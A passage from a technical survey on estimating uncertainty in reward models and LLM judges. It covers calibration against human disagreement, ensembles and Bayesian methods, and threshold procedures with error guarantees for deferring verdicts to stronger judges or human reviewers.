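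$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\pi(x)]$$

which is zero only when everyone agrees about everything. To improve its score, the oracle would have to misreport what people think.

They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, before and after temperature scaling.

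| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, rescaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the human vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Rescaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by almost four fifths but barely moved its predictions towards the actual votes, and fewer predictions closely matched the votes afterwards. ChaosNLI is a deliberate collection of borderline items, so the effect would be smaller on ordinary data, but given the disagreement rates that Zhang and colleagues found, it would not be negligible for preference data.

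Calibration makes sense again if the outcome is the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, since the oracle's 0.6 then matches a 60% frequency. But Judge B would also be calibrated by this measure. Baan and colleagues therefore propose comparing the predicted and actual vote shares on each item, which requires many votes per item.

Majority labels cause the same problem in training. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and measured the average probability the models gave to the response they scored higher. With majority labels, this probability was 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.66 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Training on every individual vote lowered the figures to 0.67 and 0.58. With either kind of label, the probability was about as high on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs that didn't. A model that predicted a distribution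 of rewards for each response was better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 in AUROC.

A reward model that learns a mean and a standard deviation for each response cannot determine their scale from comparisons alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same factor leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The paper's solution is to collect two further judgements per response, on whether its quality exceeds a low bar and whether it exceeds a high one. The probabilities of a yes to each question are enough to solve for the mean and standard deviation. The resulting spread measures how much people differ, not whether the model has seen similar cases.

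### Estimating a reward model's ignorance

Methods for estimating ignorance must produce the set of plausible judges or a substitute for it. Most attach an uncertainty $u$ to each score $r$ and report the interval $r \pm \beta u$, where the developer chooses $\beta$. *RewardUQ* presents the common versions in one notation.

An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models, and $u$ is the standard deviation of their scores. The models differ in their random starting points and sometimes in their training samples. Training many large models is expensive, so developers often use one frozen language model to turn each prompt and response into a vector $z$ (an embedding). They then train several small networks, or heads, on these embeddings. A penalty keeps each head near its own random starting point so that the heads don't all converge on the same answer. The method assumes that the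 heads will agree where they have data and disagree where they don't. It also assumes that $z$ contains whatever distinguishes good responses from bad ones. If two responses have the same embedding, each head gives both the same score, so disagreement between heads can't reveal what the embedding left out.

Adapter ensembles relax that second assumption. Each member has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights inserted into the layers of the language model, so it can learn its own representation of the text. All members still start from the same pretrained model.

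Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single model by switching off a random selection of its internal units, scoring the response, and repeating with a new selection. One version applies this to a policy trained directly on preferences, whose implied reward for a response is proportional to the log of how much more likely training has made it. Developers who use dropout assume that switching off units at random produces about the same variation in scores as gaps in the training data would. They also choose the dropout rate, which affects the spread of scores regardless of the data.

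A Bayesian last layer replaces the ensemble with a formula. The score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, $r = \theta^\top z$, with a normal prior on the weights. After training, the uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the winner and loser in comparison $i$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, every $w_i$ is 1, and 99 training pairs differ by one unit along a feature such as politeness, while none differ in dosage accuracy. A response one unit along the politeness feature has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and a response one unit along the dosage feature has an uncertainty of 1. The weights $w_i$ should be larger for close comparisons, but *RewardUQ* follows a common shortcut and sets them all equal. The labels then drop out of the formula altogether, and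 $u$ depends only on which differences the training pairs covered. That suits a measure of ignorance. The method assumes that preference is linear in the embedding and, like an ensemble of heads, that the embedding is adequate.

Distance-aware networks treat a case as uncertain when it lies far from the training data. Xu and colleagues used a method of this type, SNGP, in their pairwise reward model. The network turns a prompt and two responses into a vector $h$, then into features $\phi(h)$, and computes a raw margin $g$. The final margin is

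$$p = \frac{g}{u}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(h)}$$

where $\Sigma$ shrinks in directions that the training data cover well. A raw margin of 2 means a probability of 0.88 on a familiar pair with $u = 1$, and 0.62 on an unfamiliar one with $u = 4$. Only one model and one pass are necessary. On two benchmarks unlike its training set, the model's average uncertainty was higher than on the training data, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The assumption here is that distance inside the network reflects unfamiliarity in the world. The method limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps, but a new kind of bad response that lands near good training examples will still look familiar.

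An uncertainty estimate labelled "epistemic" may not measure a model's ignorance. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) trained a system to recognise facial expressions and produced separate estimates for ambiguous faces and unfamiliar images. Disagreement among annotators had a correlation of 0.66 with the ambiguity estimate and 0.59 with the estimate meant to capture ignorance.

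### The free constant in an ensemble

The free constant in each reward model's scores can inflate the spread of an ensemble. Write the score from model $k$ as

$$r_k(x,y) = s(x,y) + C_k(x) + e_k(x,y)$$

where $s$ is common to all the models, $C_k(x)$ is the model's arbitrary constant and $e_k$ is its error on that response. If these are independent, the variance of the raw score across models is $\text{Var}(C) + \text{Var}(e)$. In a margin between two responses the constant cancels, which leaves $2\,\text{Var}(e)$ if the two errors have equal variance. Without the constants, margins would vary twice as much as raw scores.

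Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured both quantities for ten reward models trained the same way on the same data. The table gives the average variance across the ten models on each part of RewardBench.

| Part of RewardBench | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
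| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Margins varied less than raw scores everywhere, so most of the raw spread came from the constants. The models' margins were almost identical on reasoning and differed mainly on chat. Raw scores alone would have suggested slightly more uncertainty about reasoning than about chat.

The constant also distorts intervals computed separately for each response. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 11 and 10. Both models give a probability of 0.73 that the first response is better. Yet each response's score has a standard deviation of 7.1 across the models. An upper bound on the probability that pairs the first response's highest plausible score with the second's lowest is almost 1, and the matching lower bound is almost 0.

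Centring the scores solves this problem by removing the constant. Eisenstein and colleagues centred scores with a penalty during training, and note that an ensemble's median or minimum score is otherwise meaningless. A developer can also centre scores after training by subtracting each model's average score for the prompt. In the medicine example, this changes the scores for response A from 7.0, 0.5 and −4.0 to 3.0, −0.5 and −0.5. Their standard deviation falls from 5.5 to 2.0, which is half the standard deviation of the margins. A pairwise model doesn't need centring because it has no such constant.

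### An early test of ensembles

The first careful test of these ideas on language reward models, Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), gave a discouraging result. It used comparisons between two summaries of the same Reddit post. The main reward model had 417 million parameters, and Gleave and Irving also tried versions with 117 million and 1.3 billion. Each member of an ensemble began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialised final layer. They then trained each member's whole network, giving each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 at random so that every member saw a different half of the data.

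The ensemble's averaged probabilities were well calibrated, including on summaries of news articles, which the models had not trained on. Gleave and Irving then tested whether the ensemble could choose useful comparisons to label. From a pool of almost 93,000 comparisons, they repeatedly drew 16 at random and obtained the label for the one rated most informative, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison with the probability closest to one half did no better than choosing at random. They suspected that this rule wasted labels on summaries that people disagree about, but choosing the comparisons on which the ensemble's members disagreed most did no better either.

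To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, they needed the true probabilities. They trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and drew new labels from them. Then they trained ensembles on a subset of those labels and compared each ensemble's variance with its actual error, measured as the divergence between its probability and the true one. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members. With 42 members it rose to at most 0.36, the best result for any model size, on the news articles. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so in that case the variance explained about an eighth of the variation in error.

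The free constant can't explain this result, because they computed the variance from the probabilities for pairs. They attributed it instead to the models' shared starting point. Models that begin as copies of one pretrained network and train briefly on similar data tend to be wrong in the same places. The test covered only one narrow task, and it used another reward model's scores as the "truth". Even so, these judges had good calibration plots while their uncertainty estimates were poor at identifying where they were wrong, and the plots did not reveal the problem.

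Eisenstein and colleagues tested the shared-starting-point explanation the following year. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. But when used to select the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time on both preference tasks. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses. Separate pretraining therefore makes disagreement more informative, as Gleave and Irving had predicted, but it doesn't make the models independent, because all five runs used the same kind of text and the same preference data. Some mistakes appeared in every model in an ensemble, such as a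 high score for a long reply that didn't answer the question.

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model five times. Researchers have since mostly tried to get better estimates from one pretrained model, using centred scores, pairwise training or distance-aware layers. *RewardUQ* compares such methods and suggests that the size and starting point of the underlying model matter more than which method is used. Like Xu and colleagues, it checked the estimates against recorded preferences, so neither result can be compared directly with the figure of 0.36.

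### Repeated sampling and panels of LLM judges

Developers usually have no access to an LLM judge's weights, so they can only gauge its uncertainty by repeating the question. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and for more than a quarter of the questions, more than 20% did. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on easier comparisons would be more stable.

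These flips measure the randomness in one model's text generation. Reading them as label disagreement assumes that the model's samples vary as people's opinions do, and reading them as ignorance assumes that its answers vary when it lacks knowledge. Neither assumption is safe, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether agreement over ten samples could separate right from wrong answers among those to which models had assigned at least 95% probability. The AUROC was 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model, hardly better than guessing. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

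Asking a different model reveals more. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses, scores from three judge models varied two to four times as much as scores from one judge asked ten times. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built an estimator on this gap:

$$u = \text{similarity among the model's own answers} - \text{similarity to other models' answers}$$

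A model gets a high value if it always gives the same answer but never agrees with the other models. The tests covered five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and summaries. Repeated sampling fails when a model's own samples agree, but in those cases wrong answers had clearly higher values than right ones. The measure worked best on tasks with a single correct answer.

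In the literature on uncertainty estimation, the standard term for variation within one model is "aleatoric". The term is misleading for a judge, because a judge could return the same verdict ten times on a pair that splits its annotators evenly.

Disagreement between models isn't purely a sign of ignorance either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human coders in 14 studies and found that the models disagreed with each other most on the texts that also divided the humans. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that they are right. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three inexpensive judges all contradicted the human vote on 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, when independent errors would have produced 3.5%. A shared blind spot could explain the excess, but so could unusual votes, because each comparison had only one voter and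 competent judges will all disagree with an odd choice. When the researchers averaged over many votes to compare whole systems, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23, which suggests that unusual votes explain much of the excess.

### Separating the two in an LLM judge

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes a way to estimate both uncertainties for a judge whose internals are hidden. The judge predicts how a group of annotators would divide over the possible labels. A statistical model treats that prediction as if it were worth a certain number of real labels, called the trust $\lambda$, and adds the real labels already collected. If the judge predicts shares $q$, and $c$ counts the real labels in each category, the belief about the true shares is a Dirichlet distribution:

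$$p \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\lambda q + c)$$

Suppose the judge predicts an even split between two labels and $\lambda$ is 5. With no real labels, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.13 is ignorance. After ten real labels that also split evenly, the total is still 1 bit, but ignorance has fallen to 0.05. A regression estimates how much to trust the judge on each item, based on features such as the judge's stated confidence and the item's similarity to others that experts have already labelled.

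The first experiment used 500 simulated three-sided dice, so Lail knew the true probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. The descriptions were uninformative, weak, directional or strong. Between zero and ten actual rolls then served as labels. Here "disagreement" means the true randomness of the die. Error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

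| Estimate | Correlation with true disagreement | Correlation with true error |
|---|---|---|
| Label disagreement | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Judge's ignorance | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracked the quantity it was meant to measure and had little relation to the other quantity. As the number of rolls grew, estimated ignorance fell from 0.19 to 0.05, while estimated disagreement stayed near its true value. Lail made the regression's task considerably easier, though, by including in its input which of the four kinds of description each die had. A real system would have to infer how much information the judge had.

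The judge's stated confidence was useless as a guide to its accuracy, since higher confidence went with slightly larger errors across all the dice. On a scale of 0 to 100, confidence averaged 91 for dice with no information, where the error was 0.53, and 15 for dice with a strong description, where the error was 0.007. For dice with weak descriptions, confidence averaged 0.4, though the error was about the same as with no information.

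The second experiment used real disagreement among annotators on 3,113 ChaosNLI items. The judge's predictions of how the 100 annotators had voted had an average error of 0.46, while two random halves of the annotators differed by only 0.16. The judge's confidence averaged 90. Lail revealed between zero and ten votes per item, then used each of several rules to choose 10% of the items for one more label, and measured how much the new labels reduced total error.

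| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than chance. Lail had planned a different headline comparison, between entropy and a score related to ignorance, the expected value of one more label. Ranking by that score removed 12.7 units of error, but its advantage over entropy was too uncertain to count as a result. The ignorance ranking's lead over entropy disappeared at smaller budgets and grew at larger ones.

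Sending the items with the fewest labels first worked about as well as the full model, even though that rule doesn't use the judge. The two performed similarly because the regression found almost nothing to distinguish the items and treated every prediction as worth about five labels. With trust nearly constant, the ranking by ignorance mostly follows the label counts, which varied only because Lail had revealed different numbers of votes. In many deployments, nearly every item has no labels, and with equal trust the ignorance ranking would almost match the entropy ranking that failed here. The method would then depend on the regression detecting which items are unfamiliar to the judge, and so far it has done that only for dice.

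## Deferring to a stronger judge or a human

Suppose a company uses a cheap judge to check the answers of its support chatbot. It can accept each verdict, or it can pay a person or a stronger model to review it. A review costs $c$, a wrong verdict that nobody catches costs $L$, and for now the reviewer is always right. If a verdict is wrong with probability $p$, accepting it costs $pL$ on average, so the company should defer to the reviewer when

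$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

With $c = 1$ and $L = 20$, the threshold is 0.05, so the company should accept only verdicts that are at least 95% likely to be right. The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer.

But the company doesn't know $p$, only the judge's stated confidence. Suppose the judge states a confidence of 0.97 for a group of verdicts, but only 85% of them are right. Using the stated confidence, the company calculates an expected loss of $0.03 \times 20 = 0.6$ per verdict, which is less than the price of a review, so it accepts them all. It actually loses an average of $0.15 \times 20 = 3$ per verdict, when reviewing them would have cost 1 each.

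The same judge may still rank its verdicts perfectly from most to least likely to be wrong. Whether this ranking is enough depends on how the company chooses which verdicts to defer.

### Budgets, costs and error caps

If the company can pay for only 100 reviews per 1,000 verdicts, it should review the 100 verdicts most likely to be wrong. It never compares a probability with $c/L$, so inflated confidence does no harm as long as it ranks the verdicts correctly. AUROC is a suitable measure of this ranking when calculated over right and wrong verdicts instead of good and bad responses. When it is close to 0.5, reviewing the least confident verdicts will usually find no more errors than reviewing verdicts at random.

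A company that can buy as many reviews as it likes only needs to know whether each verdict's probability of error is above or below 0.05, so the judge only has to be calibrated at that threshold. Suppose a judge assigns 0.6 confidence to verdicts that are right 90% of the time. This calibration error is large, but the company loses nothing by it because it would defer those verdicts at either number. Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 verdicts are the overconfident ones described above and the confidences for the other 900 are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is only 0.012, yet the company loses 200 more than if it had sent those 100 verdicts to a reviewer.

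Many users of LLM judges can't quantify the harm of a mistake, so they set a cap on errors instead, for example that at most 10% of accepted verdicts may be wrong. They then use a labelled sample to find the lowest confidence threshold that meets the cap. The confidence scores don't have to be probabilities for this, but the better they rank correct verdicts above wrong ones, the more verdicts users can accept. The cap may not hold in use if later cases differ from the labelled ones.

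A 5% cap on errors limits the average error rate across accepted verdicts, while a cost threshold of 0.05 applies to each verdict. Suppose a judge accepts 900 verdicts with a 2% error rate and 100 with a 30% error rate. That makes 48 errors in 1,000, which is within the cap. But accepting one of the 100 riskier verdicts costs 6 on average and reviewing it costs 1, so the cost rule would defer all 100.

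### Fitting a threshold with a guarantee

Meeting a cap on disagreement with humans in the labelled sample doesn't guarantee meeting it on new cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a procedure that does provide a guarantee, for a judge that compares two responses. The judge gives a verdict on some cases and abstains on the rest, an approach the paper calls selective evaluation. The user chooses a cap $\alpha$ on disagreement with the human majority and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of exceeding it.

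1. Collect a labelled sample, run the judge on it, and record each verdict and its confidence. The main experiments used 500 comparisons.
2. Set a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Count the $n$ cases with at least that confidence, and the $k$ verdicts among them that disagree with the human majority.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. This is the highest rate $R$ at which seeing $k$ or fewer disagreements would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

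$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Binomial}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

4. If the bound is no higher than $\alpha$, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first failure, and keep the last threshold that passed.

With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$ and 100 labelled cases at or above the threshold, five disagreements give a bound of 9.1%, which passes, while six give 10.3%, which fails. A judge with no disagreements still needs 22 cases to pass, or 230 if the cap $\alpha$ is lowered to 1%.

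Testing the thresholds in a fixed order limits the chance that a bad one is chosen by luck. Someone who tried every threshold and kept the most permissive one that passed would have many chances to pass by accident. Here, the procedure can end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the cap only if the highest such threshold passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of labelled sample, the judge agrees with the human majority on at least $1-\alpha$ of the cases it accepts.

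This argument holds even if the confidence is uncalibrated or uninformative. But if the confidence is uninformative and the judge isn't accurate enough to meet the cap across all cases, the procedure will accept very few of them. Jung and colleagues therefore developed a better confidence signal, called simulated annotators. The method prompts the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one person's past preferences, and averages the probabilities. Compared with the ordinary token probability, it raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 and cut the ECE from 0.22 to 0.10 for GPT-4 on a benchmark of chat responses.

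The procedure extends to a cascade, in which a cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is high enough and passes the rest to a more expensive one. The user fits the cheap judge's threshold first, then uses the labelled cases on which it abstained to fit the next judge's threshold, and so on, dividing $\delta$ equally among the judges. Jung and colleagues built a cascade from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared it with two simpler ways of setting a threshold for GPT-4 alone. They repeated each test with 1,000 random splits into labelled and test cases, and counted how often agreement on the accepted test cases reached the target.

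| Method | Summaries, 90% target: cases accepted | Runs that met the target | Chat responses, 85% target: cases accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold that just meets the target on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

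The method in the top row treats GPT-4's confidence as calibrated, and it misses the target almost every time on chat. The method in the middle row sets its threshold from the labelled sample but leaves no margin for sampling error, so it misses about half the time. The cascade meets the target in just over 90% of runs, as $\delta = 0.1$ implies. GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of the chat comparisons that the cascade accepted.

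To test the method on unfamiliar cases, they fitted the thresholds on responses from one group of chatbots and evaluated them on responses from another. The success rate stayed above 90%, but the change was mild because the prompts and annotators came from the same platform. A larger change would break the guarantee. For example, the judge whose estimate was 0.8 for both everyday and medical questions had an error rate of 20%, which rose to 32% when users asked more medical questions. Shifts like this are normal in reinforcement learning, and a threshold that keeps errors under a cap on the earlier questions can exceed it on the later ones without any sign of this in the labelled sample.

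### Later versions of the procedure

Researchers have since tried to accept more verdicts under the same cap. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a simpler test. If $k$ of the $n$ accepted verdicts in the labelled sample are wrong, a threshold passes when

$$k - \alpha n \le -1$$

For a 10% cap and 100 accepted cases, this method allows nine errors, where the procedure of Jung and colleagues allows five. Its guarantee is weaker, because the error rate stays under the cap only on average over possible labelled samples. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the cap. In experiments with four open-weight judges and three benchmarks, the average error rate at a 10% cap was between 9.7% and 9.9%. On MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B could accept 25% of the cases and Llama-3.1-70B 54%.

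*SCOPE* also compares several confidence signals, and its results show that calibration error can be misleading in this setting. Its proposed signal averages the judge's token probabilities over both orderings of the two responses. The table compares this signal with stated confidence for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, averaged probability | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, averaged probability |
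|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| RewardBench | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.073 | 0.112 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

Someone who chose between them by ECE would pick stated confidence on every benchmark, even though it is slightly worse than a coin toss at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Stated confidences that cluster around the judge's overall accuracy, much like Judge B's, would produce this pattern. They would be useless for choosing which verdicts to review, and a threshold on them could accept few cases under a strict cap.

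Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) also try to rank verdicts better by confidence, in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They show that agreement with humans does not always rise with the confidence from simulated annotators. They instead train a small neural network to combine the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example preferences into one confidence score. Training penalises the network whenever a verdict that humans agreed with does not score higher, by some margin, than one they disagreed with. For Llama-3-70B on AlpacaEval, another set of chat comparisons, the share of such pairs in the wrong order fell from 38% to 28%.

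Jin and colleagues then used the learned score in the cascade procedure, with a target of 85% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$. The better of two cascades met the target in 94.8% of runs on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but in only 79.2% on summaries and 51.6% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Simulated annotators did worse on all four. Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to confidence scores that rank cases poorly, but this can explain only part of them. The argument for testing thresholds in a fixed order works for any score, so a poor ranking should reduce the number of accepted cases without breaking the guarantee. Something else probably differed between the labelled and test cases, or between the procedure in theory and in practice. Until the cause is known, users should check the error rate on fresh labels even if their threshold comes with a guarantee.

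Abstaining is wasteful if more information would settle the case. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies judges that check factual answers without a reference solution. The judge first relies on what it learned in training. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and judges again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-14B could decide about 45% of cases without searching when errors were capped at 20%.

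With two thresholds, the guarantee holds for any pair fixed in advance, but the method searches over all pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most cases, so the chosen pair may again have passed by luck. A stricter variant divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. With 100 candidate values for each threshold and $\delta = 0.05$, a pair with no errors on the sample would need 55 accepted cases instead of 14 to pass a 20% cap.

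### What the reviewer would add

So far the reviewer has always been right. Once reviewers can be wrong, low confidence in the first judge's verdict is no longer a sufficient reason to defer. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derived the best possible rule for two classifiers in sequence. Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability that the first judge is wrong on case $x$, and $p_2(x)$ the probability that the second is wrong. In the notation used here, deferring pays when

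$$p_1(x) - p_2(x) > \frac{c}{L}$$

If the second judge never errs, this reduces to the basic rule. If it errs equally often on every case, the first judge's confidence still puts cases in the right order, and only the threshold changes. But if the second judge's error rate varies, that order can be wrong. Suppose the first judge is wrong 45% of the time about which of two poems is better, and the second judge 44% of the time. On algebra problems, they are wrong 25% and 2% of the time. A rule based on the first judge's confidence sends the poems first, which prevents one error per 100 reviews, while sending the algebra problems first would prevent 23.

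Jitkrittum and colleagues showed the problem with image classifiers. They paired a small general model with a larger one trained on every dog picture in the dataset but only a few percent of the other pictures. The confidence rule kept sending the larger model non-dog pictures, which it classified poorly. They got a better rule by training a separate small network to predict, from the small model's output probabilities, when the larger model would be right and the small one wrong. This rule usually gave higher accuracy for the same number of deferrals. It also helped when some labels were random and when the mix of classes changed between training and testing. When the larger model had trained on all the pictures, the network did no better than plain confidence, and in one test it fitted its training cases closely but failed on new ones.

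A pair of responses that divides people evenly resembles an item with random labels. The first judge is unsure about the pair, so a confidence rule defers it, but no reviewer can predict the next person's choice better than chance. When the budget for deferrals is limited, it therefore works best to choose them with an estimate of the judge's ignorance, the kind Lail used to choose items for expert labels.

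Human reviewers can be wrong too, and there is evidence that they are less reliable on the cases that AI judges defer. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each chat comparison in a sample. On average, the more popular response received 90.2% of the votes where their cascade had given a verdict and 81.5% where it had abstained. A randomly chosen reviewer would therefore have disagreed with the majority on 18.5% of the deferred cases, nearly twice as often as on the others.

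At that error rate, the reviewer's own mistakes add an average of $0.185 \times 20 = 3.7$ to the review's cost of 1, so deferring costs the company 4.7. It should now defer only when the judge's probability of error exceeds $0.05 + 0.185 = 0.235$, almost five times the original threshold. The verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.97 and a true accuracy of 85% would be cheaper to accept after all, at an average loss of 3 each, if reviewers were this unreliable on them. A majority vote of three reviewers would cut the error rate to about 9% if their mistakes were independent, but the reviews would cost 3, for a total of 4.8 including the remaining mistakes.

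This objection applies when "right" means agreeing with a majority, or with a fact the reviewer might get wrong, but not when the reviewer's own opinion is the standard, as when an assistant asks its user which of two drafts to send. In every other setting, following the basic rule leads to too many reviews. Correcting this requires estimating the reviewer's error rate on the deferred cases, because an average over all cases would be too optimistic.

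### From a reward model to an LLM judge

Xu and colleagues applied the distinction between ignorance and disagreement to reward models. They sent a pair to the LLM judge DeepSeek-R1 only when their pairwise model's distance-based uncertainty was high. A small margin alone was not enough, because they reasoned that a stronger judge can make up for missing data but can't settle a matter of taste. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

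| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs gave 86% of the improvement from sending it all of them. The gains came mainly where DeepSeek-R1 was much better than the reward model. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% on the chat part. On RewardBench's safety questions, sending random pairs gave higher accuracy than sending uncertain ones at the highest rate of deferral (91.6% against 90.0%). DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on uncertain pairs, so the same number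 of calls took about 13% more time on RewardBench. Choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave better results than choosing them at random for the same amount of time.

Random selection is a weak baseline, so the comparison doesn't show whether distinguishing ignorance from disagreement helped. Deferring the pairs with the smallest margins might have worked as well, but Xu and colleagues did not report results for such a rule.

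They also used the combined system to train a policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, the reward model compared them in pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 judged the uncertain pairs instead. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 28.1% with the reward model alone. When they sent about 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, it was 29.8% with uncertain pairs and 28.5% with random ones. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval were 25.4%, 26.5% and 26.0%, respectively. These differences are small compared with the unexplained variation in the results. For instance, sending 6.4% of pairs at random reduced the Arena-Hard win rate to 26.5%, although replacing a few of the reward model's answers with better ones should not make the policy worse. The benchmark results are good evidence that the uncertainty estimate finds errors, but the evidence that this produces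 better policies is much weaker.

### A cheap judge in front of an expensive one

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of deferral between LLM judges. It used JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. JEV cost \$0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with \$12.18 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two were about equally accurate when the answer could be found directly in the text, as in judging chat quality or checking a claim against supplied evidence. JEV was less accurate when the judge had to work something out, by 14 points in mathematics and 28 in logic puzzles.

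Their cascade shows each pair of responses to JEV in both orders and averages the probabilities. It accepts JEV's verdict if the larger average reaches a threshold, and otherwise asks GPT-6, which doesn't see that verdict. For the first two tests in the table, they fixed the threshold at 0.9 in advance, using 96 labelled pairs. For the last test, they used two new sets of problems with objectively correct answers. They chose a separate threshold for each set from 100 labelled pairs, then ran the cascade live.

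| Test | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Pairs sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| New problems (570 pairs) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two judges made different mistakes and JEV's confidence was usually low on the pairs it got wrong. On the new problems the cascade matched GPT-6 exactly. But JEV was often wrong there, so even with a good confidence signal the cascade had to send three quarters of the pairs to GPT-6. It therefore saved only a quarter of the cost and almost no time.

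Li and colleagues set no price on errors. They chose the cheapest threshold at which the cascade lost no more than two percentage points of accuracy to GPT-6. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the cascade is right and GPT-6 wrong on labelled case $i$, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. Their stricter rule requires

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

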